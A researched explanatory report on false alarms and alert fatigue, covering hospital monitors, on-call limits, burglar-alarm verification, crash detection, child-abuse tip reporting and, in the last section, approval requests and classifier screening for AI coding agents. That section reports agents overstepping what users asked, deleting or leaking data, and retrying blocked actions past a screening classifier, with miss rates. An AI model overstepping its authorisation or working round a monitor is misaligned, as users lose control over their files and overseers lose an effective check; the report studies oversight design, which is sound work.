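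Some researchers avoid the problem of changing patients by using old records to calculate how different settings would have affected the number of alarms. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* estimated that lowering the slow-heartbeat limit from 40 to 35 beats a minute would remove 8% of those alarms, adding an extra 10-second delay would remove 55%, and doing both would remove 97%. The corresponding figures for low-oxygen alarms were 30%, 42% and 55%. The paper calls these hypothetical maximums, because the records can't show which readings would have gone on to cross the new limit. They also can't show whether a patient recovered because a nurse responded to an alarm that the new setting would have suppressed.

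Better-designed studies remain rare. Paine, Goel and colleagues, in *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions*, found 32 relevant studies, but only eight tested a way to reduce alarms. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* found nine studies from 2021 to 2025, and many of these were also local improvement projects or comparisons without random assignment.

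### Was the quiet safe?

Boston reported no harm to patients from its changes, but a six-week trial on one ward could hardly have detected any. With 28 patients, it covered 1,176 patient-days (one patient monitored for one day). If staff normally reach one emergency too late per 1,000 patient-days, a trial of that size would have 1.2 such cases on average, or 2.4 if the quieter settings doubled the risk. Even with the risk doubled, staff would have about a one in three chance of seeing at most one case. To have an 80% chance of noticing the doubling, they would need about 10,000 patient-days, or roughly a year, and would have to know the normal rate precisely.

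The Boston hospital extended the approach to nine other wards, so patient-days accumulated much faster. According to ECRI, the hospital later said that its medical and surgical wards with this type of monitoring had no incident reports or resuscitation calls after the pilot. This is more reassuring than the six-week pilot alone, though staff would file an incident report only if they realised that a quieter alarm had made a difference.

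A hospital unit that reduces its alarms can detect harm sooner by tracking something that happens more often than death. The newborn intensive care unit in *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* aimed to halve its oxygen alarms, and checked for harm by tracking how much time babies spent in the safe oxygen range. Every baby contributes to that measure every hour, so a modest deterioration could show up within weeks. About two thirds of the lower-priority oxygen alarms had stopped by themselves, but the records didn't show whether a nurse had repositioned the baby or increased the oxygen in the meantime. The team looked into that before changing anything, rather than assuming those alarms were needless.

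This problem is much harder for the operator of an AI monitor that looks for threats of violence. Attacks are far rarer than emergencies on a heart ward, so a higher threshold could double the number of missed attacks without anyone noticing for years. The operator could instead track how many less serious but still troubling conversations the monitor stops flagging, though this check is useful only if the new threshold affects both kinds of case similarly.

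### A limit for engineers on call

In its handbook chapter on being on call, Google allows engineers at most two incidents per 12-hour shift, while a control-room operator at the industry target could have up to 144 alarms in the same time. Google's limit is much lower because it accounts for all the work an incident requires. Google estimates that finding the root cause, fixing it, writing a report on what went wrong and dealing with the follow-up work takes six hours on average, so two incidents fill a shift.

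Google counts incidents rather than pages, so ten pages about one failed database use only half the allowance of two incidents per twelve-hour shift. The limit is also less strict than it seems, since two six-hour incidents fill the whole shift, and a queue at 100% utilisation grows without limit. The limit is still workable because most of the six hours' work can wait. The engineer has to restore the service at once but can write the report the next day. Shifts with two incidents should therefore be exceptions, and Google wants most shifts to have none.

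The six-hour figure is an estimate from Google's own experience, and Google has not published an experiment comparing teams with different limits. The reasoning is still easier to adapt than the number. A team that reviews an AI agent's alarms could work out how long a proper response takes, including the time to fix the cause of a false alarm, and set its limit from that. If reviewers only have time to dismiss false alarms, the same ones will return the next day, as they did on the ward in Boston.

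Google also has a way to enforce the limit. If a service keeps exceeding it, the on-call team can make the developers who built the service answer its pages until it improves. The people best able to fix a noisy alarm then have to deal with it, much as Naor's toll charges senders for the delay they cause. This works inside a company, where both teams have the same management, but a hospital can't make the manufacturer of its monitors answer their alarms.

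The handbook also warns against too few incidents. Engineers who are rarely on call lose confidence and forget how the system works, so Google wants each engineer to take a shift at least once or twice a quarter and to practise on simulated failures. A very accurate alarm system would make this problem worse, because its alarms would be rare and the people receiving them would have almost no recent experience of a real one.

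## Automatic reports to police, emergency lines and tip lines

An alarm sent to the police usually passes between separate organisations, unlike a page inside Google, and the receiver has to deal with the sender's mistakes. Burglar alarms have the longest record of this arrangement.

When a burglar alarm sensor in a house goes off, it alerts a monitoring company, which typically phones the house. If nobody answers, or the person who answers doesn't know the code, the company calls the police. The phone call is a weak check because a call to an empty house goes unanswered whether the alarm is real or false. Blackstone, Hakim and Meehan (2020), in *Burglary reduction and improved police performance through private alarm response*, report that 94–99% of US police responses to burglar alarms are to false alarms, and that these responses make up 10–20% of calls to the police. Each takes about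 11 minutes of dispatchers' time and usually 20 minutes for two officers. In the early 2000s, these responses took up the equivalent of about 35,000 officers' work. In Boulder, Colorado, the police responded to 4,915 alarms in 2014 and 2015, ten of which were real, according to the City of Boulder's *Reducing False Alarms*.

Most police forces put burglar alarms near the bottom of the queue. Officers in Salt Lake City used to take 40 minutes on average to reach one. The average was also 40 minutes in Sandy Springs, Georgia, where The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports that false alarms made up 17% of calls to the 911 centre. Low priority makes sense when only about 1% of alarms are real, but it makes responding to the real ones less useful, because the burglar has usually left by the time officers arrive. Blackstone and colleagues cite a study of Californian cities in which 16,000 alarm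 responses led to 8 arrests.

### A guard before the police

In December 2000, Salt Lake City stopped sending officers to burglar alarms until somebody had confirmed signs of a break-in, a policy called verified response. The alarm company sends a private guard, usually for about $35. A guard who finds a broken window calls the police, who now treat the call as top priority. Alarms that a person sets off, such as panic and robbery alarms, still go straight to the police.

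Having private guards check alarms first probably saved time, although a second check normally adds delay, because guards typically arrive within 6 to 15 minutes. It was also cheaper. The police put the cost of a response at $60, so if 1% of alarms are real, sending a guard to every alarm and officers only to the real ones costs $35.60 per alarm, compared with $60 for sending officers to all of them.

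| Year | Police responses to alarms | Real alarms among them | Average time to reach a top-priority call | Burglaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 10,542 | 97 | 10 min 3 s | 2,831 |
| 2000 | 9,439 | 64 | 12 min 4 s | 2,169 |
| 2001 | 898 | 5 | 11 min 12 s | 2,209 |
| 2002 | 803 | 10 | 5 min 32 s | 2,512 |
| 2008 | 619 | 7 | 4 min 39 s | 2,022 |
| 2015 | 307 | 3 | 5 min 53 s | 2,018 |

Police responses to alarms fell by 90% in a year and did not return to their earlier level. The Salt Lake City Police Department's *Verified Response* reports that this saved 8,482 officer hours in the first year, or about one hour per alarm avoided.

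It is harder to say what the city gained from those hours. Blackstone and colleagues emphasise that the time from dispatch to arrival at a top-priority call fell by more than half. But almost all of the reduction in alarms came in 2001, when that time fell by only 52 seconds, and the large improvement came a year later. They suggest that the department needed time to adapt its planning. The size of the improvement is also hard to explain. The 8,482 hours saved equal the work of about four full-time officers, which can make a large difference when officers are almost fully occupied. But the patrol force shrank from 239 officers to 198 between 2000 and 2001, a loss about ten times as large as the saving. Something else probably helped, and Blackstone and colleagues mention that the state rebuilt and widened motorways around the city during the period.

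The evidence on burglaries is weaker still. Blackstone and colleagues used synthetic control, which here means comparing Salt Lake City with a weighted mix of other cities chosen to resemble it before the change. Salt Lake City had 560 fewer burglaries a year than the mix, a difference equal to 26% of its burglaries in 2000. Other models gave reductions of 7% to 23%. The researchers had only nine cities to choose from, and 27% of the mix was Stockton, California, which cut its police force and went bankrupt in 2012. If burglaries rose there as a result, Salt Lake City would look better than it should. Blackstone and colleagues say they do not claim causation. Their figures are good evidence against a lasting surge in burglaries after the police stopped coming to unconfirmed alarms, but they are not good evidence that the policy prevented any burglaries.

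Real alarms among the police responses also fell, from 64 to 5. Police may have recorded guard-confirmed break-ins under another heading, or some real alarms may have gone unconfirmed. Which of these happened matters more than the share of remaining responses that were to real alarms. That share stayed at about 1% because nearly all panic and robbery alarms were also false.

### What the alarm industry objected to

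The Utah Alarm Association took out a full-page newspaper advertisement against the Salt Lake City rule, and lobbyists for Californian alarm companies later told city councils that burglaries had risen there. Burglaries did rise by 16% in the first two years. American City & County's *Salt Lake Police Cut False Alarms By 90 Percent* reports that a review of the 2001 cases found shoplifting and other thefts counted as burglaries, and that without them burglaries had fallen by 1.9%. That correction doesn't explain the larger rise in 2002. Burglaries later declined, which makes the lobbyists' argument look weak, though nobody could have known that at the time.

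A second objection is about safety. Stan Martin, whose coalition sued Sandy Springs over its alarm rules, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that homeowners might check their own alarms to avoid a fine and walk in on a burglar. The worry is reasonable because a guard's fee gives homeowners the same incentive. Salt Lake City's guards are not supposed to confront intruders, but homeowners have no such instructions.

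The industry also pointed to a poll, cited in SecurityInfoWatch's *Verified Response Law Isn't Working*, in which only 10% of registered voters felt more protected under the rule. Almost three quarters of business owners said that, other things equal, they would avoid a city that didn't guarantee an immediate police response to alarms. But Salt Lake City didn't provide an immediate response before the rule either.

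Alarm companies had money at stake. New alarm permits in the city fell by 62% between the five years before the rule and the five years after. If alarms deter burglars, as most of the studies that Blackstone and colleagues review suggest, the lost sales also harm residents. Under the old rule, however, the average alarm owner received a subsidy of about $43 a year in police time, and each household without an alarm paid about $8 towards it. Households without alarms had too little at stake to come to council meetings, but the owners and companies, who stood to lose much more, did come.

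### Fines, permits and scores

Most US cities still send the police and fine owners for repeated false alarms. They use permits to identify whom to bill. Before 2000, Salt Lake City did not charge for the first four false alarms and charged $100 for each one after that. The average owner caused fewer than one police response a year, so most never paid. Under the rule that replaced this one, the fine for a false alarm that brings the police starts at $50 and reaches $400 for the fifth in a year.

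The police department says permits, warnings, fines and suspensions had only a modest effect before verified response. Blackstone and colleagues note that more than 90% of alarms remain false wherever cities have tried such measures. But the number of police responses is a better measure of a fine's effect than the percentage of alarms that are false. If 98 of 100 alarms are false and a fine prevents half of the false ones, 96% of the remaining alarms are still false, but the police have 51 alarms to attend instead of 100.

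Verified response without a charge may not achieve much either. Two years after adopting verified response, Milwaukee had 97% fewer false alarms, but Broomfield, Colorado, had only 7% fewer. A senior police official in Broomfield told Blackstone and colleagues that the city rarely imposed fines and let officers respond to alarms when they weren't busy. Letting them respond isn't necessarily a mistake, since it delays almost no other calls when there are officers to spare.

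Some police forces stop responding to addresses with the most false alarms. Cobb County, Georgia, put more than 3,000 homes on a no-response list. This saves police time, but it also means they won't respond to a real burglary alarm at one of those homes. Boulder also suspends its response to repeat offenders, but never for panic or robbery alarms. Such exemptions give alarm companies a reason to mislabel alarms, much like senders who mark everything as urgent. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing suggests charging for every false panic alarm and forbidding companies to classify ordinary burglar alarms as "duress" alarms. Redlands, California, relies more on trust. Under its ordinance, *Verified Response Required*, police initially presume that a company has verified any alarm it reports as verified.

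A newer approach is to grade alarms. The Monitoring Association's *ANSI/TMA-AVS-01 2024 Alarm Validation Scoring Standard* (2024), from a trade body of monitoring companies, has five levels:

| Level | What the monitoring centre knows | Call to the police? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No call for service is warranted | No |
| 1 | Little or nothing beyond the alarm itself | Yes |
| 2 | A person is present, or very probably is, with unknown intent | Yes |
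| 3 | There is a confirmed threat to property | Yes |
| 4 | There is a confirmed threat to life | Yes |

A busy force could send officers only to levels 3 and 4, while a less busy one could include level 2. The police chiefs' international association has endorsed the standard. Unlike verified response, it still lets an alarm with no supporting evidence reach the dispatcher, so it helps more with triage than with reducing the number of calls. The levels also describe evidence rather than probability. A cleaner who forgets the code would produce a level 2 alarm, and the definitions don't indicate how often that is the explanation. The monitoring centre assigns the level on behalf of a customer who wants the police to come, so it has a reason to assign too high a level. A police force could discourage this by recording, for each company, how many alarms at each level turn out to be real.

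### Phones and cars that call for help

Unlike burglar alarms, which pass through a monitoring company, a phone can call an emergency line directly. Apple introduced crash detection with the iPhone 14 in September 2022. If the sensors register what looks like a severe car crash, the phone sounds a warning and calls the emergency services unless the user cancels in time. Calling has to be the default when the user doesn't respond, because the driver may be unconscious.

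A skier's hard fall can trigger an iPhone's crash detector, and skiers often don't notice the phone buzzing under several layers of clothing. The New York Times reported in February 2023 that the emergency centre in Summit County, Colorado, which has several ski resorts, received 185 automated crash calls between 13 and 22 January. Dispatchers sometimes had to put other callers on hold to find out whether anyone was hurt. Apple adjusted the detector in software updates that winter. The detector also contributed to a rescue in December 2022, after a car fell about 300 feet into a canyon in the Angeles National Forest, outside Los Angeles. An iPhone with no mobile signal reported the crash by satellite, and a helicopter crew lifted out both occupants. Nobody can say whether they would have died without the phone, but they might have waited a long time for help.

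On many Android phones, pressing the power button five times calls the emergency services. This shortcut doesn't rely on a detector, but it can still go off by accident in a pocket. In June 2023 Britain's National Police Chiefs' Council said it was one cause of record numbers of 999 calls. Devon and Cornwall Police received 169 silent calls in 19 hours on one Sunday and said each could take up to 20 minutes to resolve, or at most about 56 hours of work in total. Google replied that phone makers control how the feature works on their devices, and that it was giving them guidance on preventing accidental calls. The police advised people to switch the feature off, but those who do can't use it in an emergency.

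Europe's eCall system uses a stricter trigger. Since 31 March 2018, new models of car sold in the EU have had to call 112 automatically and send their location after a serious crash, typically when an airbag inflates. This largely avoids false calls caused by skiing or by carrying a device in a pocket, although people can still press the car's manual call button by mistake. Before eCall became compulsory, the European Commission predicted that it would bring help 40% faster in towns and 50% faster in the countryside, and could save up to 2,500 lives a year. Counting the lives it has actually saved would require knowing when help would have arrived without it.

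### How a platform's report reaches the police

The largest automatic reporting system is for child sexual abuse material. US law requires online platforms to report this material when they become aware of it. Platforms often find it by comparing each file's hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, with the hashes of known images. They then report it to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US non-profit, has run since 1998.

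NCMEC tries to work out where the user and the child are and passes the report to the police there. In the United States, the report often goes to one of 61 regional task forces, which may investigate, give it to a local force or take no action. NCMEC also labels images, for example by the child's estimated age, so that its systems recognise them when they appear again. Of the 21.3 million reports in 2025, 77% concerned users outside the United States, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. NCMEC escalated more than 53,000 as urgent, or about one in 400.

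For the Stanford University study *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024) interviewed 66 people at platforms, police forces, NCMEC and elsewhere. They found that the volume of reports was overwhelming, but that triage was the deeper problem. Two reports may each describe a user who uploaded one illegal image. Investigators might find nothing more in one case and discover that the user is abusing a child in the other, but an officer cannot tell from the reports which to investigate first.

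Some bottlenecks are technical. Platforms leave fields blank or fill them in wrongly, and NCMEC struggles to keep engineers because technology companies pay more. Many reports concern memes, which are illegal images that people share in outrage or as a bad joke. The reporting form has a box for memes, but when a platform doesn't tick it, an officer has to open the case to find out that there is little to investigate.

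Others are legal. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled that the government needs a warrant to open a reported file unless someone at the platform has already viewed it. If a platform reports a hash match automatically and nobody has looked at the file, NCMEC can't look either, and the police may need a warrant just to find out how serious the case is. A few seconds of review by the platform can therefore save an officer hours or days. But platforms have a decent reason to skip this review, since it exposes their staff to the images.

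A 2016 ruling held that NCMEC acts as part of the government, which makes it harder for NCMEC to ask platforms for better reports. If it told platforms what to search for, their searches might also count as government searches, and the evidence might become unusable in court. Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* (2024) explains that NCMEC is therefore reluctant to put best practices in writing, and that new staff at platforms have to learn them from other companies. The study recommends that another non-profit publish a list of the most important report fields.

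Even so, the tips lead to arrests far more often than burglar alarms do. Estimates for the United States range from 5% to 7.6% of tips, compared with 0.05% for the alarm responses in California. An officer in one state estimated that 3.8% of its tips in 2022 led to the rescue of a child or to contact with a child who was being blackmailed. Both arrest estimates for tips come from police sources and cover only reports that went to the task forces.

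### Why reports are not victims

The CyberTipline received 36.2 million reports in 2023, 20.5 million in 2024 and 21.3 million in 2025. According to the campaign group Fight the New Drug, NCMEC attributes the fall in 2024 to changes in reporting, including a new feature for "bundling" viral content, so the fall doesn't mean that abuse nearly halved. Bundling is a form of deduplication that lets a platform group thousands of shares of one clip instead of reporting each separately.

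US police seem to be receiving more reports even though the total number has fallen. The regional task forces received 908,762 reports in 2023. In 2025, NCMEC traced 1.9 million reports to individual US states. The two counts cover slightly different things, since some reports go to other agencies, but if all 1.9 million went to the task forces, each would receive about 85 a day.

The number of reports also depends on what the law allows platforms to look for. NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* says that when EU rules barred voluntary scanning in December 2020, reports about EU countries fell by about 58%. A temporary exemption later allowed scanning again, but it expired on 3 April 2026, so European figures for 2026 may well fall again without any change in the amount of abuse. NCMEC's *Data Insights* warns that its figures do not measure how common a crime is or how many children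 are abused.

The number of reports is often higher or lower than the number of offenders or victims. If a man uploads the same photograph forty times from two accounts, a platform may send forty reports about one offender and one child, who may now be an adult. A single video of three children may lead to one report about three victims, and abuse that nobody films or detects produces no report. Hundreds of reports can involve one offender, and images of one child have appeared in submissions to NCMEC more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. Of the 29.4 million images that companies submitted in 2025, 48% were unique, as were 28% of the videos.

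The same caution applies to AI companies. OpenAI sent 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025, and its *Trust & transparency* gives 126,597 for the first half of 2026, an increase of 69%. OpenAI says that it may report the same user or file more than once, and that the total includes supplements with more information about the worst cases. The increase could reflect more abuse, more users or better detection, and readers can't tell which from the totals.

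Reports linked to generative AI are even harder to interpret. NCMEC announced that it had received 440,419 such reports in the first half of 2025, according to HSToday's *Surge in Online Crimes Against Children Driven by AI*. But Pfefferkorn points out in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that companies tick the form's single "Generative AI" box for different reasons. Amazon had filed hundreds of thousands of these reports about images it found while collecting training data, not images made by AI. Even without Amazon's reports, NCMEC counted more than 400,000 AI-linked reports for 2025, and it couldn't determine the role of AI in over 200,000 of them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026).

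### Tips that police cannot use

In early 2026, a New Mexico court heard a lawsuit in which the state's attorney general accuses Meta of putting profit before children's safety. Benjamin Zwiebel, a special agent with the state's task force, testified that it receives many tips from Meta and that they are often no help (Arab 48, *تقارير الذكاء الاصطناعي من "ميتا" تربك تحقيقات استغلال الأطفال*, 2026). Another officer, who asked not to be named, said that tips to his department had doubled between 2024 and 2025, and that many of the thousands arriving each month lacked the image, video or text needed to go further. Other tips described no crime. NCMEC has no power to discard unusable tips before passing them on.

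Meta denies the state's allegations. It said that it has supported law enforcement for years and that the Justice Department has praised its fast cooperation, which helped lead to arrests. It also said that it sent 13.8 million of the 20.5 million reports in 2024. The complaint was about how many of those reports police could use, which that figure doesn't measure.

The officers' testimony comes from a lawsuit against Meta, but NCMEC described similar problems to Chuck Grassley, the Republican senator who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee. The committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026) summarises NCMEC's findings. Meta sent roughly 11 million reports in 2025, and the nearly 1.2 million about online enticement and child sex trafficking had problems with consistency and quality. Some false positives came from a classifier meant to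 catch users who lie about their age. Despite sending so many reports, Meta failed on 11 occasions to escalate signs that a child was suicidal. Other companies left out basic facts. Only 4% of Grindr's reports included any location, down from 35% the year before, and police who gave feedback on Snapchat's reports judged over 80% of them unusable.

Some officers think companies over-report to protect themselves. The REPORT Act, a US law from 2024, extended companies' reporting duty to enticement and child sex trafficking and raised the penalties for failing to report. Reports of enticement rose by 158% in 2025 and reports of trafficking by 323%. Takáts's model of bank reports predicts this response when banks are fined heavily for missed reports but not for needless ones. Grassley (2026) adds, in a letter to NCMEC, that the law doesn't specify what a report must contain. A nearly empty report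 may therefore protect a company as well as a complete one, and it takes less work to write.

NCMEC instead says reports rose because the new duty is revealing trafficking that had gone unreported. Both explanations may be partly right. Separating them would require comparing how many tips in the new categories helped police find a child or an offender before and after the law changed.

Penalties also can't explain every bad report. More than 90% of those from xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, were initially unusable because they contained too little information about the user. After NCMEC took the matter to X Corp., which runs the social network X, xAI resubmitted all of them with more detail. It already had the information, which suggests neglect rather than fear of a fine. The Stanford researchers had heard in interviews that executives are sometimes unwilling to assign engineers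 to the reporting software.

Amazon's case is the most extreme. In 2025 it scanned public web data for known abuse images before training AI models on the data. A spokesperson quoted by Techdirt said the company intentionally used an "over-inclusive threshold". Amazon removed and reported all 1,098,047 files that the scan flagged. According to a letter from Amazon (2026) to Grassley, people later reviewed the files and confirmed 4,376, a precision of 0.4%. Amazon retracted the rest of the reports.

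The low threshold was sensible for removing files, because losing a million harmless files makes little difference to a training set of billions. Amazon used the same threshold for reporting, which needs a higher one because every report takes up someone's attention. The reports also contained no information about a suspect or a location, so police could not have acted even on the 4,376 real ones. In Amazon Photos, the company's storage service for customers, human reviewers confirm each match, and Amazon reported 21,437 images from 3,069 accounts in the same year.

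Public criticism seems to have improved companies' reports. NCMEC had already told TikTok that it routinely reported unrelated content, and TikTok had replied that it had higher priorities and couldn't say when it would fix the problem. Grassley wrote to eight companies in April 2026, and in August NCMEC told him that all eight had made substantive changes, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026). TikTok had greatly reduced its unrelated reports, Grindr had begun to include locations more often, and Meta had fixed a fault that produced about 3,900 duplicates in 2025. This summary comes from Grassley, who takes credit for the changes, and it doesn't include the share of tips police can now use.

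The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Holds Big Tech's Feet to the Fire* describes Discord's decision to combine its reports into 12-hour batches to avoid duplicates. This should spare officers from reading repeated reports about the same user. But it could delay a report by up to 12 hours, so reports about a child in immediate danger need a separate route.

### Who checks and who pays

| Alarm | Check before the authority is contacted | Who pays if it is false |
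|---|---|---|
| Burglar alarm, usual US practice | The monitoring company phones the building | Mostly taxpayers, and owners after repeated false alarms |
| Burglar alarm, verified response | A guard or another witness looks for a break-in | The owner |
| Crash detection on a phone | The user can cancel | The emergency line and its other callers |
| Automatic eCall | None after the car detects a crash | The emergency line and its other callers |
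| CyberTipline report | At some platforms, a person views the file | NCMEC, the police and anyone wrongly reported |

Verified response provides a good check on alarms and bills the person who can prevent the next false one. Both are hard to apply to phones that detect car crashes, because sending someone to look would take too long and a fee would encourage people to switch the feature off. A phone maker can improve the detector for millions of users at once, but emergency lines have no way to charge the company for their time.

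A fee for each false tip about child abuse would give platforms a reason to check, but it could also make them hold back uncertain tips that are real. It would be safer to require platforms to have a person view each file and to include any details they have that police need. This would also protect users, because someone wrongly reported may be investigated for one of the most serious crimes. A homeowner whose alarm was false loses at most a few hundred dollars.

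Human review would be a heavy burden for a company the size of Meta, but not for every sender. At ten seconds per file, one person working full time could have checked all of Amazon's flagged files in about a year and a half. Amazon had people review them only after it had sent more than a million reports.

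## Approval requests from AI agents in daily use

Coding agents, which write software and run commands on a user's computer, have mostly asked the user for approval before taking a risky step. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask by default before it changed a file or ran almost any command. Users approved 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

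Such a high rate could mean that nearly all the requests were harmless, or that people had stopped reading them. It is hard to tell which from the rate alone. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who refuses only the dangerous ones approves 99.9%, and a user who reads nothing approves 100%. Real users refuse more than 0.1%, but they may be objecting to a clumsy method rather than to a danger. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that repeated approval may reflect delivery pressure. Someone in a hurry may know that a request deserves a closer look and approve it anyway.

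Users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents before starting work. They evidently read some of what the agent shows them, though a plan also contains more to disagree with than a single command does.

### Finding out whether people read the requests

The most direct test is to plant a dangerous request. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's command-screening classifier blocked 937 of the dangerous commands (89%). Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped 943, six more than the classifier alone.

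Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Unlike Turan's simulation, this test measured real people, who started far below the perfect reliability that Turan assumed. The drop may overstate fatigue, because Anthropic doesn't say that it chose the position of the dangerous command at random, and the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. The testers also had no files of their own at risk, and a developer whose own database is at stake might read more carefully. The 13.6% figure is therefore better evidence that people can approve commands without reading them than of how often developers do so.

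Reading time is easier to record, but it can't show whether the reader had enough information. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions about an agent's requests, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, a user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so a conventional request doesn't show the problem. Volunteers who saw conventional requests took a median of 16 seconds and approved 55% of the unsafe ones.

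Other volunteers saw the user's original instruction, the file's history and a one-sentence summary of what the action would do. They approved 24% of the unsafe requests but took 33 seconds, and their approval of legitimate requests fell from 92% to 86%. Most of the improvement came from the extra information, since a plain log with the same facts reduced unsafe approvals to 33%. The further drop with the summary could be due to chance.

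Another useful measure would be how often users later undo something they approved. Anthropic has published a similar measure, based on sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026. A model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. But users choose the mode, and Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems, so more damage may have been possible in the sessions with manual approval.

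Developers' accounts also suggest that many requests get little attention. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the share was 61%. Code review does not replace checking actions, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code.

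### What experienced users do instead

Users who have had fewer than 50 sessions with Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). By 750 sessions, the share is over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that as users gain experience, they move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

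Part of the increase is expected, since a user who approves every step can refuse one instead of interrupting. Most interruptions also seem to concern the quality of the work. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow or doing too much (17%). In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers said they intervened when an agent misunderstood the task, but only 34% when it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Users are also unlikely to interrupt in time to stop a command that deletes a folder in under a second.

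Many users have switched the requests off, much as hospital staff switched off alarms they couldn't keep up with. In June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. Other users had written rules that approve any command run through Python. Since a Python program can do almost anything, such a rule is nearly as broad as approving everything. OpenAI found the same kind of rule among users of its coding agent, Codex.

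*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of the 290, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request contained too little information for the user to judge it. Because the reports cover only failures, they can't show how often automatic approval causes harm. They do suggest that too many requests can lead users to turn on automatic approval and stop reviewing requests altogether.

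### Asking less often

Designers can reduce the number of requests by letting users set a rule for each type of action. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. One group reviewed each of an agent's 18 actions. Another first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but that group blocked only 40% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 60% in the first group.

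Automatic approval was not the main reason, because people chose "ask" for 81% of their rules and then approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about. The group that judged every action approved 40%. Writing rules may have made people feel already protected, but the experiment didn't test that. It does show that fewer requests don't necessarily lead to better decisions, at least in a session too short for much fatigue.

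A sandbox is a closed-off part of the computer in which an agent can work freely but cannot reach other files or unapproved websites. Sandboxing cut permission requests by 84% in Anthropic's internal use, according to the company's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025). The protection works even when nobody is paying attention, but someone has to configure it, and tasks that need outside access can't run inside it. An agent can also do more than the user wanted without leaving the sandbox.

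Asking only before irreversible steps would reduce requests even further. Anthropic used Claude to classify nearly a million actions by its customers' agents, and Claude classified 0.8% of them as irreversible. But irreversible steps are hard to recognise. Reading a file changes nothing on the disk, but if the agent then sends a secret from it to a stranger, nobody can take that back. The rule would also exclude questions about unclear instructions, although 57% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues wanted the agent to stop for these.

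Batching replaces many small requests with one decision about a plan or a finished piece of work. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people take these decisions more seriously, but approving a plan does not guarantee that the agent will follow it. Reviewing finished work avoids that problem, but only if the user can still undo the work. Large changes can also be difficult to check, and 55% of the surveyed developers found those across several files hard to review.

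### Letting another model screen the requests

Anthropic and OpenAI now use a second model to answer many approval requests that would otherwise go to the user. Anthropic made its version, "auto mode", the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026. By November, it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

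As Anthropic first described it, Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit the current project without a check. Most other actions go to a fast filter that leans towards blocking. If the filter blocks an action, a second stage reviews the same evidence with more careful reasoning. The fast filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions, and adding the second stage reduced this to 0.4%. But the share of dangerous actions missed rose from 6.6% to 17% in a test on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

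The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but treated the user's words as authorising more than they did. For example, a request to "clean up" proposed changes doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, published comparable tests of OpenAI's reviewer for Codex:

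| Screening model | Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 52 real actions that exceeded the user's request | 17% |
| Claude Code | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Claude Code | Dangerous commands from the study with testers | 11% |
| Codex | Artificial cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 9.7% |
| Codex | Artificial attacks through hidden instructions | 0.7% |

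The table can't show which product is safer, because the tests differ. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their reviewer can be misled and does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

When Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system stops and asks the user. A false alarm therefore usually takes up the agent's time rather than a person's, but the agent also gets several chances to get a dangerous action through. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting past the classifier, the chance that at least one of three attempts would succeed is 43%. The real figure may be much lower, because Anthropic instructs the agent not to work around a block and repeated attempts at the same thing are unlikely to be independent.

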